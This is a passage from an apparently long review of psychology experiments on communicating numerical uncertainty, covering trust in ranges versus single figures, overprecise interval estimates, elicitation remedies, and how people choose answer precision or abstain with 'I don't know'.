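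In the sports studies, people chose the adviser's number about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. The difference favored ranges in all but one of the 12 studies, though it was not always statistically significant. The adviser was a statistical model in ten of the studies, so most of this evidence is not about human advisers. In one of the two studies with a human adviser, some people saw a 75% range and others a wider 95% range, and the width made no difference. The effect of ranges did not depend on the quality of the advice, so they did not help people tell good advice from bad.

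Løhre and colleagues list *The Appeal of Vague Financial Forecasts* (Du, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) among studies in which people preferred precise statements, while other researchers cite it as evidence that ranges can make experts more credible. Both interpretations could be right if investors distrust a single figure but also dislike a very wide range.

### Why the studies disagree

One likely reason is that participants in the climate experiments saw a wide range and a narrow one together, while most participants in the trust studies saw only one version. A range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some people and doubled it for others, but this made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed.

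The climate teams also gave no best guess, which seems to matter because it leaves listeners to work out what to expect. In their third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues presented a fall in unemployment in several ways. People trusted "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as "116,000" alone. Trust dropped by about half a point when the text said only "between 17,000 and 215,000". But it dropped by a similar amount for "116,000 (±99,000)", which gives the same range and includes the best guess. How a speaker writes a range can therefore affect trust as much as whether they include a best guess.

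The stakes also differed. In the trust studies, nothing depended on participants' answers. Gaertig and Simmons paid participants for accuracy, but those who followed the adviser submitted the best guess whether or not it came with a range, so the range only added information. These experiments don't show how people would react to a coarse answer given in place of a precise one, which would leave them worse off.

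People also seem to react differently to words and numbers, but the words in this comparison are less precise. A numerical range shows how much higher or lower the outcome could be, whereas "It could be somewhat higher or lower" does not. People may therefore dislike verbal warnings because they leave out the size of the doubt, not because they are verbal. Juanchich and Sirota, in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, make a similar criticism of research on how speakers choose to express doubt, where experimenters have often compared a vague phrase with an exact percentage.

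Very mild wording can fail to convey uncertainty. When van der Bles and colleagues wrote "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", people trusted the numbers as much as they did without the added words, but also thought them no less certain. Katzir and Ariel's participants clearly understood that "about 30" allows for other numbers when they had to consider its meaning, but readers of a news story seem to pass over such words.

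### What happens when errors come to light

Gaertig and Simmons summarize earlier research as showing that people prefer overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily find out which advisers were accurate.

Two papers examined what happens when listeners can find out whether a speaker was right. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) had people choose between two witnesses to a car accident. Once people knew about the witnesses' mistakes, they believed the one whose confidence had matched what that witness knew. A witness who had been unsure about a detail could get it wrong and remain credible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that people gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. But when information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate.

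These experiments varied how sure the speaker sounded, not how precise the answer was, so they don't directly test whether the same penalty applies to a speaker whose ranges are too narrow. The penalty may apply there too, because a narrow range also conveys confidence.

There is some evidence that people respond to ranges in much the same way after seeing some of them miss. In three of their studies, Gaertig and Simmons first showed some participants the adviser's predictions for recent baseball games alongside the results, so these participants could see when a result had fallen outside the adviser's range. This did not significantly change the effect of giving a range.

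Numbers may also protect a forecaster's credibility better than words when an unlikely event happens. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2017, 2018) studied how credible people found forecasters who had called an event "unlikely" or given it a "20%" or "10–30%" chance. The wording made no significant difference before the outcome was known. After the event happened, people found forecasters who had given a number or a range more credible than those who had said "unlikely". One possible reason is that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, while "a 20% chance" also reminds people that it might.

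### Speakers who use imprecision to persuade

Speakers may choose to be vague even when they know the exact answer, but the experiments so far treat a vague statement as a sign of doubt. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, paired 500 senders with 500 receivers. Each sender knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and sent a message to a receiver, who had to estimate that chance. Senders could choose between a number, such as "66 percent", and a phrase, such as "it is probable".

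Only 14% of senders chose words over numbers when they earned more if the receiver's estimate was accurate. The share was 25 percentage points higher when they earned more if the estimate was high, or if it was low. In a second study, academic researchers described the results of research papers to government policymakers. An incentive to make the results look large raised the use of words by 29 percentage points, from 13%.

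Senders also used numerical ranges to persuade. In another version of the first study, they chose between a single number and a range 10 points wide. An incentive to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. Thaler and colleagues think that imprecision makes it easier to mislead without lying. If the true chance is 57 percent, "between 55 and 65 percent" is true even though its midpoint is 60, whereas "60 percent" would be false. Most senders stayed close to the truth when they gave a number, even when they would have earned more by exaggerating. Senders who preferred words slanted their verbal messages more than their numerical ones.

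The tactic worked. Receivers' estimates were 22.7 percentage points higher when their sender wanted a high estimate than when the sender wanted a low one, and verbal messages misled them most. The half of receivers who knew what their sender stood to gain still didn't allow for it enough. In ordinary conversation, a listener may not know the speaker's motives, and the same range could come from an honest speaker who is unsure or from one who knows the answer but doesn't want to say it.

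## Experiments in which people are asked for intervals

Even people who are trying to be accurate can give misleading ranges, because they tend to make them too narrow. The classic demonstration, first reported in 1969, is in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982). For each of several uncertain quantities, such as total US egg production (an example Block and Harper mention), students gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value. Only 2% of the ranges should have missed, but 42% did.

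Many researchers have since found the same error, which Moore and Healy named overprecision in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). When people give ranges with 90% confidence, the ranges usually contain the true answer between 30% and 60% of the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). Alpert and Raiffa found that people don't widen their ranges enough even after a warning.

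### Three ways of asking for an interval

In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster tested whether the wording of the request matters. They asked three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions, on subjects such as history, geography, business and sports.

One group answered by marking one interval on one of several scales, which differed in how wide their intervals were. For the date of the first transatlantic flight, the coarsest scale had a single interval covering the whole range of dates, and finer ones had intervals of a century, a decade or five years. People in this group could also write down an exact year, and they answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. A second group gave a low and a high value that they were 95% sure enclosed the truth. A third group gave a best guess and a margin of error, such as "1930, plus or minus 15 years".

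| Measure | Choice of scale | 95% interval | Plus or minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 55% | 43% | 45% |
| Typical width | 11.4 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| Typical error, as a multiple of width | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| Widening needed for a 95% hit rate | 9 times | 17 times | 15 times |
| Correlation between width and error | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

People who had to be 95% sure gave intervals about as wide as those of people who imagined they were chatting to a friend, with no significant difference between the groups. The first group's intervals contained the truth more often, largely because its answers on the coarsest scale always did. Without those answers, its hit rate was 46%.

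None of the people who gave 95% intervals was well calibrated. Even the best of them needed intervals five times as wide to contain the true value 95% of the time, and the median person needed intervals 17 times as wide. For example, if someone estimates the US population at 200 to 260 million, widening that interval fivefold around the same midpoint would give 80 to 380 million. Widening it 17-fold would give a range from below zero to 740 million, which is too wide to be useful.

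The first group used the coarsest scale for only 16% of their answers, although an answer on that scale could never be wrong. They did choose coarser scales when they knew less. If they had answered every question on the finest scale, they would have been right 5% of the time, and on the second-coarsest scale 67% of the time. The answers they actually gave varied much less in accuracy, and were right between 37% and 56% of the time on each scale except the coarsest. On those scales, people therefore settled for being right about half the time.

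### What the width of an interval predicts

In these experiments, the middle of an interval was typically 0.7 to 1.1 interval widths from the truth. An interval misses when that distance is more than half a width, so many missed, but usually not by much. In the group that chose among scales, about 80% of answers had a middle within one and a half widths of the truth, and fewer than 2% were off by more than ten widths. A listener who hears "1920 to 1930" from one of these people should therefore think of it as "1925, give or take 15 years". Yaniv and Foster likewise suggest treating an intuitive interval as a prediction of how large the error will be.

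The correlations between interval width and error, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, support this advice but probably overstate how well people know their own limits. The questions involved quantities of very different sizes, and people will give a wider interval for the height of Mount Everest in feet than for the number of countries in the United Nations. They will usually make a larger error too. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if people had no idea which answers they knew best.

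Narrower intervals can indicate higher or lower accuracy, depending on whether one compares people or questions. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (Schul and Yaniv, 1997) reports five experiments with general-knowledge questions. People who gave narrower intervals had lower hit rates than other people, but questions that drew narrower intervals had higher hit rates than other questions. A computer simulation reproduced this reversal.

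Both patterns can occur together. Suppose people's best guesses miss by about 5 years on an easy question and 50 years on a hard one, but their intervals widen only from 10 years to 40. The intervals for the easy question will contain the truth more often, even though they are narrower, because people do not widen their intervals enough when they know less. On either question, though, someone who gives a narrower interval than equally knowledgeable people will miss more often. So a listener comparing two people's answers to the same question should not assume that the narrower one is more likely to contain the truth.

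### Misjudged knowledge or reluctance to be vague

People might give intervals that are too narrow because they overestimate what they know. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in 1980 that people search their memories harder for evidence that supports their answer than for evidence against it. *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, by Hansson, Juslin and Winman, offers an explanation that doesn't require this bias. In their account, people think of a small sample of relevant values and treat its spread as the spread of all the possibilities, which is usually larger.

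A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose someone thinks of four plausible values and gives the range from the lowest to the highest. If the truth is like a fifth value drawn from the same pool, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth among the five. It falls inside the range if it ranks second, third or fourth, which happens three times in five. With *n* values, the chance is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so the person would need to think of 19 values to be right 90% of the time.

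Yaniv and Foster instead attribute narrow intervals to people's wish to be informative. They point out that listeners can tell at once whether an answer is informative but may not learn until much later whether it was right, so speakers are rewarded sooner for being precise. They cite experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), who described a person and asked whether the person belonged to a narrow category, such as the physics department, or a broader one that contained it, such as the natural sciences. People often chose the narrow category, even in one study where the broader one had a higher expected payoff.

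If this explanation is right, someone who gives too narrow an interval does not necessarily hold a mistaken belief. They may know that the interval could easily miss the true value, but consider a wider one too vague to be worth giving. In *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern defend this as a reasonable way to answer.

### Whether width depends on the confidence requested

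Someone who overestimates their knowledge but follows instructions should still give a wider interval when asked for more confidence. If their beliefs follow a bell curve, their 90% interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as their 50% interval.

Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, asked people for intervals at high and low levels of confidence, expressed in both numbers and words, and found that the intervals stayed about as wide. People were therefore very overconfident when asked for 90% intervals, but less so when asked for 50% intervals or allowed to choose their own. Dorst and Mandelkern describe another study in which 99% intervals were not significantly wider than 75% intervals.

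These results suggest that people choose a width that seems sensible and largely ignore the percentage. The sampling account can explain some of this, because someone who has thought of only four values may give their whole range whether asked for a 90% or a 99% interval. It has more trouble explaining intervals at low levels of confidence. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel and colleagues, 2020) reports that Budescu and Du (2007) found 90% intervals too narrow, 70% intervals about right and 50% intervals too wide. If people simply thought they knew more than they did, the 50% intervals would have been too narrow as well.

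### How people rate intervals they have already given

A more direct test is to ask people how likely their own intervals are to be right. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people could have 50% confidence or less in intervals that were supposed to be 90% certain. In a study that Dorst and Mandelkern describe, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many contained the true value. Their average estimate was six, but it should have been nine.

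These people clearly were not 90% certain of their intervals. They may have been unwilling to give wider ones, or they may not have understood what a 90% interval was. Another possibility, based on the sampling account, is that they thought of new values when rating their intervals, found that some fell outside, and became less confident.

People still overestimate their hit rates. McKenzie and colleagues note that when people estimate how many of their intervals are right, their answers usually fall between the confidence requested and the true hit rate. Someone might give 90% intervals, think that 60% of them are right, and be right 45% of the time. Reluctance to be vague could explain the gap between 90% and 60%, but not the gap between 60% and 45%, which shows that the person has also misjudged their own knowledge.

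Mannes and Moore found signs of the same misjudgment without relying on stated intervals. According to a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, they gave people feedback on their accuracy and varied the consequences of being wrong. The more confident people were in their estimates, the less they adjusted those estimates in response to these changes and the feedback. The researchers concluded that people underestimate how much they don't know.

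The width of a person's interval may be a poor measure of their confidence. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, asked football fans to predict how many points a team would score. Fans could then take 20 cents or bet on their prediction for a chance to win 40 cents. Those who rated themselves more confident were more willing to bet (correlation 0.28), but the width of fans' 90% intervals was almost uncorrelated with willingness to bet (−0.05).

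### Asking for each end separately

Soll and Klayman (2004) compared two ways of asking for an 80% interval. Some people gave both ends of a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others answered two questions, giving a number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high. The two methods should give the same interval, since each end leaves out 10%. But Dorst and Mandelkern report that the intervals contained the answer 39% of the time with the single question and 57% of the time with the separate ones.

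Soll and Klayman suggest that people search their memory twice when they consider each limit separately, and so find a wider range of evidence. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that asking for a range, unlike asking about one limit at a time, invites an informative answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Asking separate questions solved only part of the problem, since the hit rate was still 23 percentage points too low.

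Soll and Klayman also considered whether random variation in the width of people's intervals could explain the low hit rates. Such variation causes too many misses even if the average width is right, because the narrow intervals lose more hits than the wide ones gain. They found that it contributed, but the main cause was that intervals were consistently too narrow, some only 40% as wide as they should have been.

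Teigen and Jørgensen likewise got wider intervals by asking people for "improbable" high and low values, or by asking separately for a value the answer was more than and a value it was less than. In one of their comparisons, according to Mandel and colleagues, combining one person's lower limit with another person's upper limit produced a wider interval than asking one person for both.

### Whether experts do better

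Experts can give intervals that are too narrow even on their own subject. Russo and Schoemaker (1992) asked managers in fields such as advertising and petroleum for 90% or 95% intervals about their own industries, and only about 40% to 60% of the intervals contained the true value. They also described a leading US manufacturer that used its marketing staff's range of expected sales to plan the size of a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

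McKenzie and colleagues compared experts with novices by asking 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university, such as the percentage of its students who were graduate students, and half were about the technology industry. Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so the researchers could separate the effect of expertise from other differences between the groups, such as age.

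For questions with percentages as answers, experts gave narrower intervals than novices, and their midpoints were closer to the truth. These differences nearly canceled out, so experts' intervals contained the true answer 44% of the time and novices' 41%, which was not a significant difference. Experts used their extra knowledge to give more informative answers instead of being right more often.

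For questions about other quantities, experts did somewhat better, with a hit rate of 43% compared with 36% for non-experts. Their midpoints were again closer, but their intervals were not narrower overall. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because of the size of the numbers. The correct answers averaged over 27 billion for the technology industry and about 12,000 for the university, so students may have struggled to make their intervals wide enough for the industry.

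This fits Yaniv and Foster's idea that people balance error against the width of their intervals. But it doesn't rule out that people misjudge how much they know, because experts who make smaller errors may also underestimate those errors.

When McKenzie and colleagues described the experiment to 136 other students, the students correctly predicted that experts would give narrower and better-centered intervals than novices. They also expected a hit rate of 75% for experts and 48% for novices, which was roughly right for novices but far too high for experts.

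Other studies have had mixed results. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study of currency forecasts in which professionals and well-informed amateurs both gave 90% intervals that contained the actual value only 40% to 56% of the time. In another study, auditors estimating account balances did far better, and their 98% intervals contained the correct balance 93% of the time. But the researchers had given the auditors detailed training in probability and let them revise their answers, so auditing experience may not explain the better result.

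Some apparent overprecision may come from rounding. Welsh and colleagues reanalyzed 80% intervals from 123 petroleum professionals and found that only 42% contained the true value. More than 95% of the intervals had round numbers at their ends. Welsh and colleagues argue that someone who says "100 to 500" may mean roughly 50 to 550. Widening the intervals in this way raised the hit rate to 51%, still far below 80%.

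### Remedies

People differ too much in their overprecision for a researcher to correct it by multiplying everyone's intervals by a fixed amount. In Yaniv and Foster's study, the middle half of those who gave 95% intervals needed to widen them by factors ranging from 11 to 25. In a reply quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the psychologist Jon Baron doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently, but he thinks psychological methods might help a lot.

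In a method by Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), people judge intervals instead of producing them. A person sees an interval and estimates the chance that it contains the true value. If the estimate is below the target, say 90%, the next interval is wider, and if it is above the target, the next is narrower. This continues until the estimate matches the target. The resulting intervals were less overprecise than those people produced themselves. But Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, note that people gave narrow intervals again when they went back to producing their own.

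Haran and colleagues divided the whole range of possible answers into bands and had people give each band a probability, with a total of 100%. The researchers then worked out a 90% interval by starting with the most likely band and adding neighboring ones, including only part of the last band if necessary. For example, someone might give 8% to 41–50, 23% to 51–60, 48% to 61–70 and 21% to 71–80. Their 90% interval would run from 51 to about 79.

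In the first experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents predicted the high temperature one month ahead. Their hit rate was 88% with this method and 74% when they gave a 90% interval directly. Its intervals were also wider, averaging 32°F rather than 24°F. Asking for each end separately produced intervals averaging 33°F, but the hit rate was still 74%. A few extremely wide intervals raised that average width.

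In the second experiment, 116 participants predicted the temperature in Washington, DC. Those who used the bands had a hit rate of 74%, against 29% for a separate group who gave intervals directly. The second group had only 24 people, so the 29% represents seven hits. Everyone predicted the temperature in the same city at about the same time of year, so the results might differ for other questions.

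The bands may have influenced people's answers. The researchers varied the range of temperatures and the number of bands, and both affected the width of the intervals, even though a person's uncertainty about the weather shouldn't depend on how a researcher divides the scale. When the bands were 10°F wide, however, intervals were about 33°F wide whether the range covered 100 or 200 degrees.

Hu and Simmons suspected that some people assigned probability to ranges they thought impossible because the task seemed to require it. This would widen their intervals without making them less confident. Hu and Simmons therefore asked people to rate their confidence instead of inferring it from interval width. Everyone made a best guess about a sports game or other people's preferences, some then spread probability over the possible outcomes, and everyone rated their confidence in the best guess in the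 same way. In ten preregistered studies, spreading probability usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference, although Hu and Simmons had expected it to make people less confident. They think assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

Haran and colleagues also reported that people who had first used the bands considered a wider range of values when they later gave ordinary intervals. Hu and Simmons could not replicate this. But they measured people's confidence in a best guess, not how often their intervals contained the truth, so their results don't show that the higher hit rates were wrong. Spreading probability over bands can make a person's interval more likely to contain the truth and also make them more confident in their original guess.

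## Experiments in which people choose the grain of their own answers

People who can choose how precisely to answer usually give a precise answer if they are confident enough in it and a coarser one if not. But they seem unwilling to go beyond a certain level of vagueness, even when any narrower answer would probably be wrong. When they know little, they either give an answer they don't trust or say "I don't know".

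### Choosing between two widths

Goldsmith and colleagues, three psychologists at the University of Haifa, collected two answers to every question and then let people choose between them, so they could see what each person gave up by choosing one. When people give only a single interval, researchers don't know what narrower or wider answer they would otherwise have given.

In the first experiment, 40 students answered 40 general-knowledge questions and had to guess if they didn't know. They gave two answers to each question, a fine interval and a coarse one, with widths set by the researchers. For example, they gave a 3-year interval and a 10-year interval for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title. On average, the coarse intervals were five times as wide as the fine ones. The students then went back over their answers, imagined that they were expert witnesses before a government committee,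 and circled the answer they would give for each question.

The students chose the fine answer 41% of the time, though individual rates ranged from 10% to 70%. The answers they chose were right 59% of the time. They would have been right 32% of the time if they had always given the fine answer, and 75% if they had always given the coarse one.

| Questions | Share of questions | Fine answer right | Coarse answer right |
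|---|---|---|---|
| Student chose the fine answer | 41% | 50% | 88% |
| Student chose the coarse answer | 59% | 21% | 67% |
| All questions | 100% | 32% | 75% |

Students tended to choose the coarse answer when the fine one was likely to be wrong. This barely improved their hit rate. Someone who gave the fine answer to a random 41% of the questions would have been right about 57% of the time, only two percentage points less than the students. The main benefit was that the students gave a correct fine answer to about one question in five, compared with about one in eight for random picking. The hit rate alone therefore doesn't reflect most of this benefit.

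The students could have chosen much better. Ideally, they would have given every correct fine answer and no wrong ones. Across the paper's three experiments, they gave 55% of the correct fine answers and 25% of the wrong ones.

### How well people judge their own answers

To find out why, Goldsmith and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 other students, who also estimated the chance that each answer contained the true value. The experimenter cut these estimates off the page before the students chose which answers to give. This group was more cautious, choosing the fine answer 30% of the time, and had a hit rate of 55%.

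The students were overconfident, especially about their fine answers. They gave these an average 45% chance of being right, but only 28% were. They gave their coarse answers an average 71% chance, and 65% were right. When they were completely certain, 69% of their fine answers and 81% of their coarse answers were right.

At the same level of confidence, students' coarse answers were also about 26 percentage points more likely to be right than their fine answers. Goldsmith and colleagues suggest that people judge how much they know about a question and don't allow enough for the width of the answer. This would lead them to answer too finely even if they had a sensible rule for choosing how precise to be. The students' average confidence in the fine answers they chose to give was 77%, but only 54% of these answers were right.

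Their confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, a typical student could have used confidence to pick the right one about 75% of the time.

### Two models of the choice

Goldsmith and colleagues compared two explanations of how people use their confidence. The first is a satisficing model, from the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In this model, people give the most precise answer whose chance of being right reaches a minimum, called the confidence criterion. A witness who wants to be 90% sure of the time of an accident might consider an answer to the nearest minute, then the nearest five minutes, and so on, stopping at the first one they are at least 90% sure of.

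In the rival expected-utility model, people consider how likely each answer is to be right and how informative it is, then give the answer with the best combination of the two.

The models differ on whether confidence in the coarse answer affects the choice. Suppose someone is 50% sure of the fine answer. In the expected-utility model, they favor the fine answer if they are 55% sure of the coarse one, because the coarse one is hardly any safer. If they are 95% sure of the coarse answer, it becomes much more attractive. In the satisficing model, the choice is the same in both cases, because it depends only on whether 50% confidence in the fine answer is enough.

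The results favored the satisficing model. Students' confidence in the fine answer correctly predicted 81% of their choices, whereas always predicting "coarse" would have been right 70% of the time. Adding their confidence in the coarse answer hardly improved the predictions, and its effect was the opposite of what the expected-utility model predicts. At a given level of confidence in the fine answer, students were slightly more likely to give it when they were more confident in the coarse one. Goldsmith and colleagues speculate that a general feeling of knowing about the topic encouraged students to be precise.

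Students also gave the fine answer slightly more often when the coarse interval was much wider, and so less informative, which suggests that their confidence criterion varied a little from question to question.

### Paying people for precision

Neither group had anything to gain by choosing well, so in a third experiment Goldsmith and colleagues offered money. A correct coarse answer earned one shekel, then worth about 25 cents, and any wrong answer lost one. A correct fine answer earned two shekels on half the questions and five on the other half. The analysis covered 31 students.

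If *p* is the chance that the fine answer is right and *q* is the chance that the coarse one is, the average earnings from each are:

- Coarse answer: *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1
- Fine answer worth two shekels: 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1
- Fine answer worth five shekels: 5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 1

The fine answer is therefore the better choice when *p* is more than two-thirds of *q* on the two-shekel questions, or more than one-third of *q* on the five-shekel questions. Suppose a student is 40% sure of the fine answer and 80% sure of the coarse one. The coarse answer would earn 0.60 shekels on average, and the fine one would earn 0.20 on a two-shekel question or 1.40 on a five-shekel question.

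The students chose the fine answer more often when the reward was higher, for 29% of the five-shekel questions compared with 19% of the two-shekel ones, but those answers were right less often, 45% of the time compared with 65%. Goldsmith and colleagues estimated that the higher reward lowered the average confidence criterion from 74% to 58%.

With these criteria, the satisficing model matched about 90% of the choices. A version of the expected-utility model, based on the ratio of *p* to *q*, matched 76%, which is no better than always predicting the coarse answer. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers fitted each student's criterion to the same choices they used to test the models.

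The students didn't respond as strongly as they should have. On the five-shekel questions, they seemed to require *p* to be at least 69% of *q* before giving the fine answer, about twice what the payments justified. Their confidence averaged 35% in the fine answers and 60% in the coarse ones, a ratio of 58%. By their own estimates, the fine answer was typically the better choice on these questions, yet they gave it less than a third of the time.

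Even so, the students earned an average of 14.6 shekels, compared with 9.3 for always giving the coarse answer and 3.5 for always giving the fine one. Almost none of this advantage came from adapting to the two levels of reward. When the researchers swapped the rewards between the two halves of the questions and kept the students' choices the same, average earnings fell only to 14.0 shekels. The students did well mainly because they could tell which of their fine answers were likely to be right.

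### When an answer is too vague to give

The satisficing model sets no limit on how vague an answer can be. Under the model, someone who knows almost nothing would keep widening the answer until it met the confidence criterion, even if that made it useless.

Goldsmith and colleagues had already seen signs that people don't do this. They asked five people to think aloud while answering ten of the questions in any form they liked. Someone asked how old President Kennedy was when he died might start with "a bit over 40" and widen it to "between 40 and 45", or start with "young" and narrow it to the same range. Both approaches fit the satisficing model. But people sometimes said they didn't know when they could surely have given a very broad answer that was likely to be right.

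Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore added an informativeness criterion, which sets the coarsest answer a speaker considers acceptable. In their two-criterion model, people give the finest answer that meets the confidence criterion, provided it also meets the informativeness criterion.

Whether an answer is too coarse depends partly on what people are expected to know. Ackerman and Goldsmith had three Israeli students judge which answers were reasonably informative. The students accepted "1920–1950" for Franklin Roosevelt's first election as US president but rejected "1900–1930" for David Ben-Gurion's immigration to what is now Israel. Both ranges cover 30 years, but every Israeli high school student learns about Ben-Gurion, the country's first prime minister. Americans might well have been stricter about Roosevelt.

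One question in the experiments was how many countries there are in Africa. The correct answer was then 53. Suppose two people each want to be at least 65% sure of their answer and think a range wider than 15 is too vague to give. The table shows how confident each might be in various answers, using percentages invented for illustration.

| Answer | Width | Confidence of someone who knows a fair amount | Confidence of someone who knows little |
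|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55 | 5 | 40% | 10% |
| 48–58 | 10 | 70% | 18% |
| 45–60 | 15 | 85% | 25% |
| 30–80 | 50 | 97% | 50% |
| 5–200 | 195 | Almost 100% | 90% |

The model predicts that the better-informed person will say "48–58", the narrowest range in the table that they are at least 65% sure contains the answer. "45–60" is more likely to be correct, but the model predicts that people stop widening the range once they are confident enough. The informativeness criterion has no effect here, so the older satisficing model makes the same prediction.

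The other person has no answer that meets both criteria. Only "5–200" is at least 65% certain, and it is far too wide. This person has four options:

- Say "5–200", which is what the older model predicts.
- Say "45–60", the coarsest acceptable answer, with only 25% confidence.
- Compromise with "30–80", which meets neither criterion.
- Say "I don't know".

Ackerman and Goldsmith expected that people who had to give an answer would usually make it precise enough to be informative, even if they weren't confident in it. Like Yaniv and Foster, they reasoned that listeners notice vagueness sooner than error.

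### Free choice of width on hard and easier questions

To test this, Ackerman and Goldsmith gave 24 students 20 hard questions and 20 easier ones. The students could answer with an exact number or a range of any width. Ackerman and Goldsmith told them to be as helpful as possible to a friend, given the limits of what they knew. The students rated their confidence after each answer. They then answered the same questions again at a fixed width, the coarsest that at least two of the three judges had found acceptable.

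| Measure | Hard questions | Easier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at the fixed width | 25% | 70% |
| Confidence at the fixed width | 58% | 76% |
| Hit rate with free choice of width | 37% | 63% |
| Confidence with free choice of width | 60% | 71% |

Letting students choose the width of their answers reduced the gap in hit rate between the hard and easier questions from 45 percentage points to 26, and the gap in confidence from 18 to 11. If they had applied the same confidence criterion to every question, they could have widened their answers to the hard questions until they were about as sure of them as of the easier ones.

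Overconfidence explains some of the gap in hit rate, since students overestimated their hit rate by 23 percentage points on the hard questions and 8 on the easier ones. It can't explain the gap in confidence, because the students knew they were less sure of their answers to the hard questions and still didn't widen those answers enough to be equally sure.

A gap in average confidence doesn't by itself disprove the older model. If students gave only answers they were at least 50% sure of, for instance, their average confidence could still be higher on the easier questions because they were nearly certain of more of those answers. Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore estimated each student's confidence criterion and counted the answers that fell below it.

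They estimated this in two ways. First, they found the level of confidence above which a student's answers suddenly became more common. This gave an average criterion of 69%, with 45% of answers to hard questions and 27% of answers to easier questions falling below it. Second, they compared the two answers a student gave to the same question, one with a fixed width and one with a width the student chose. If the student chose a wider answer and was more confident in it, the student had presumably not been confident enough in the fixed-width answer. This comparison gave an average criterion of 71%, with 56% of hard answers and 35% of easier answers below it.

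The chance to hedge afterward with a low confidence rating probably does not explain why students in the main experiment were willing to give narrow, doubtful answers. When 24 other students chose their widths without rating their confidence, their hit rates and widths were almost the same as in the main experiment.

Hard questions might also differ from easier ones in ways unrelated to knowledge. To rule this out, Ackerman and Goldsmith showed another 24 students short passages containing the answers to half of a set of 40 hard questions, then gave them all 40 questions. One passage said that Haifa's population had grown from about 250,000 in 1990 to 270,500 in 2000. While reading, the students only had to rate how new the information was to them. Different students saw the answers to different halves, so each question appeared equally often with and without help.

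When students could choose any width, their hit rate was 57% on questions whose answers they had seen and 38% on the others. Their average confidence was 75% and 60%, respectively. Again, more answers fell below the confidence criterion when students knew less. The proportions were 45% and 25%, estimated from how common each level of confidence was. This is the best evidence that a lack of knowledge makes people give answers they don't trust.

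### Saying "I don't know"

In their last experiment, Ackerman and Goldsmith gave the original 40 questions to 24 new students and allowed them to answer "don't know". According to the older model, nobody would need this option, because they could always give a range like "between 0 and 10 million". The students answered "don't know" to 45% of the hard questions and 30% of the easier ones, mostly when they had little confidence in their fixed-width answer.

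In the two-criterion model, people say "I don't know" when they have no answer that is both likely enough to be right and precise enough to be worth giving, even if they know something about the question. The person in the example who could say only "5–200" knows that Africa has more than four countries, but will probably still say "I don't know".

When students could say "I don't know", they withheld most of the answers they trusted least, and few of the remaining answers had a confidence below 40%. By the same method as before, the share of answers below the confidence criterion was 20% on hard questions, compared with 45% in the first experiment, and 15% on easier ones, compared with 27%. Students still gave some answers they didn't trust, perhaps because it is embarrassing to say "I don't know" repeatedly. Some answers may also have been wrongly counted as below the criterion because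 of errors in estimating the students' criteria.

The answers that students did give were hardly more accurate than in the first experiment. The hit rate was only two percentage points higher on both hard questions (39%) and easier ones (65%). Students' confidence, however, was 9 points higher on hard questions and 8 points higher on easier ones, so they were even more overconfident about the answers they gave.

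When people can abstain, the hit rate also leaves out the questions they didn't answer. *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness* (Goldsmith and Koriat, 2008) gives the example of someone who studies 25 words and later reports 12, of which 10 are correct. The hit rate is 83%, but the person has correctly recalled only 40% of the words they studied.

The same calculation for Ackerman and Goldsmith's students shows what abstention cost them. These are approximate figures, worked out from the averages.

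| Share of all questions | Hard, had to answer | Hard, could abstain | Easier, had to answer | Easier, could abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 37% | 21% | 63% | 46% |
| Wrong | 63% | 34% | 37% | 25% |
| "Don't know" | – | 45% | – | 30% |

On the hard questions, letting people abstain removed almost two wrong answers for every right one. On the easier questions, it removed more right answers than wrong ones, but it would still be worthwhile if a wrong answer did much more harm than a right one did good.

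The comparison is between two small groups of students, though they did about equally well at the fixed width. Students who could abstain may also have given narrower answers to the remaining questions, which would have kept their hit rate down. Goldsmith and Koriat point out that the benefit of withholding answers depends on how well people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence separated them perfectly, abstaining would remove only wrong answers.

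### Whether people have a limit on vagueness

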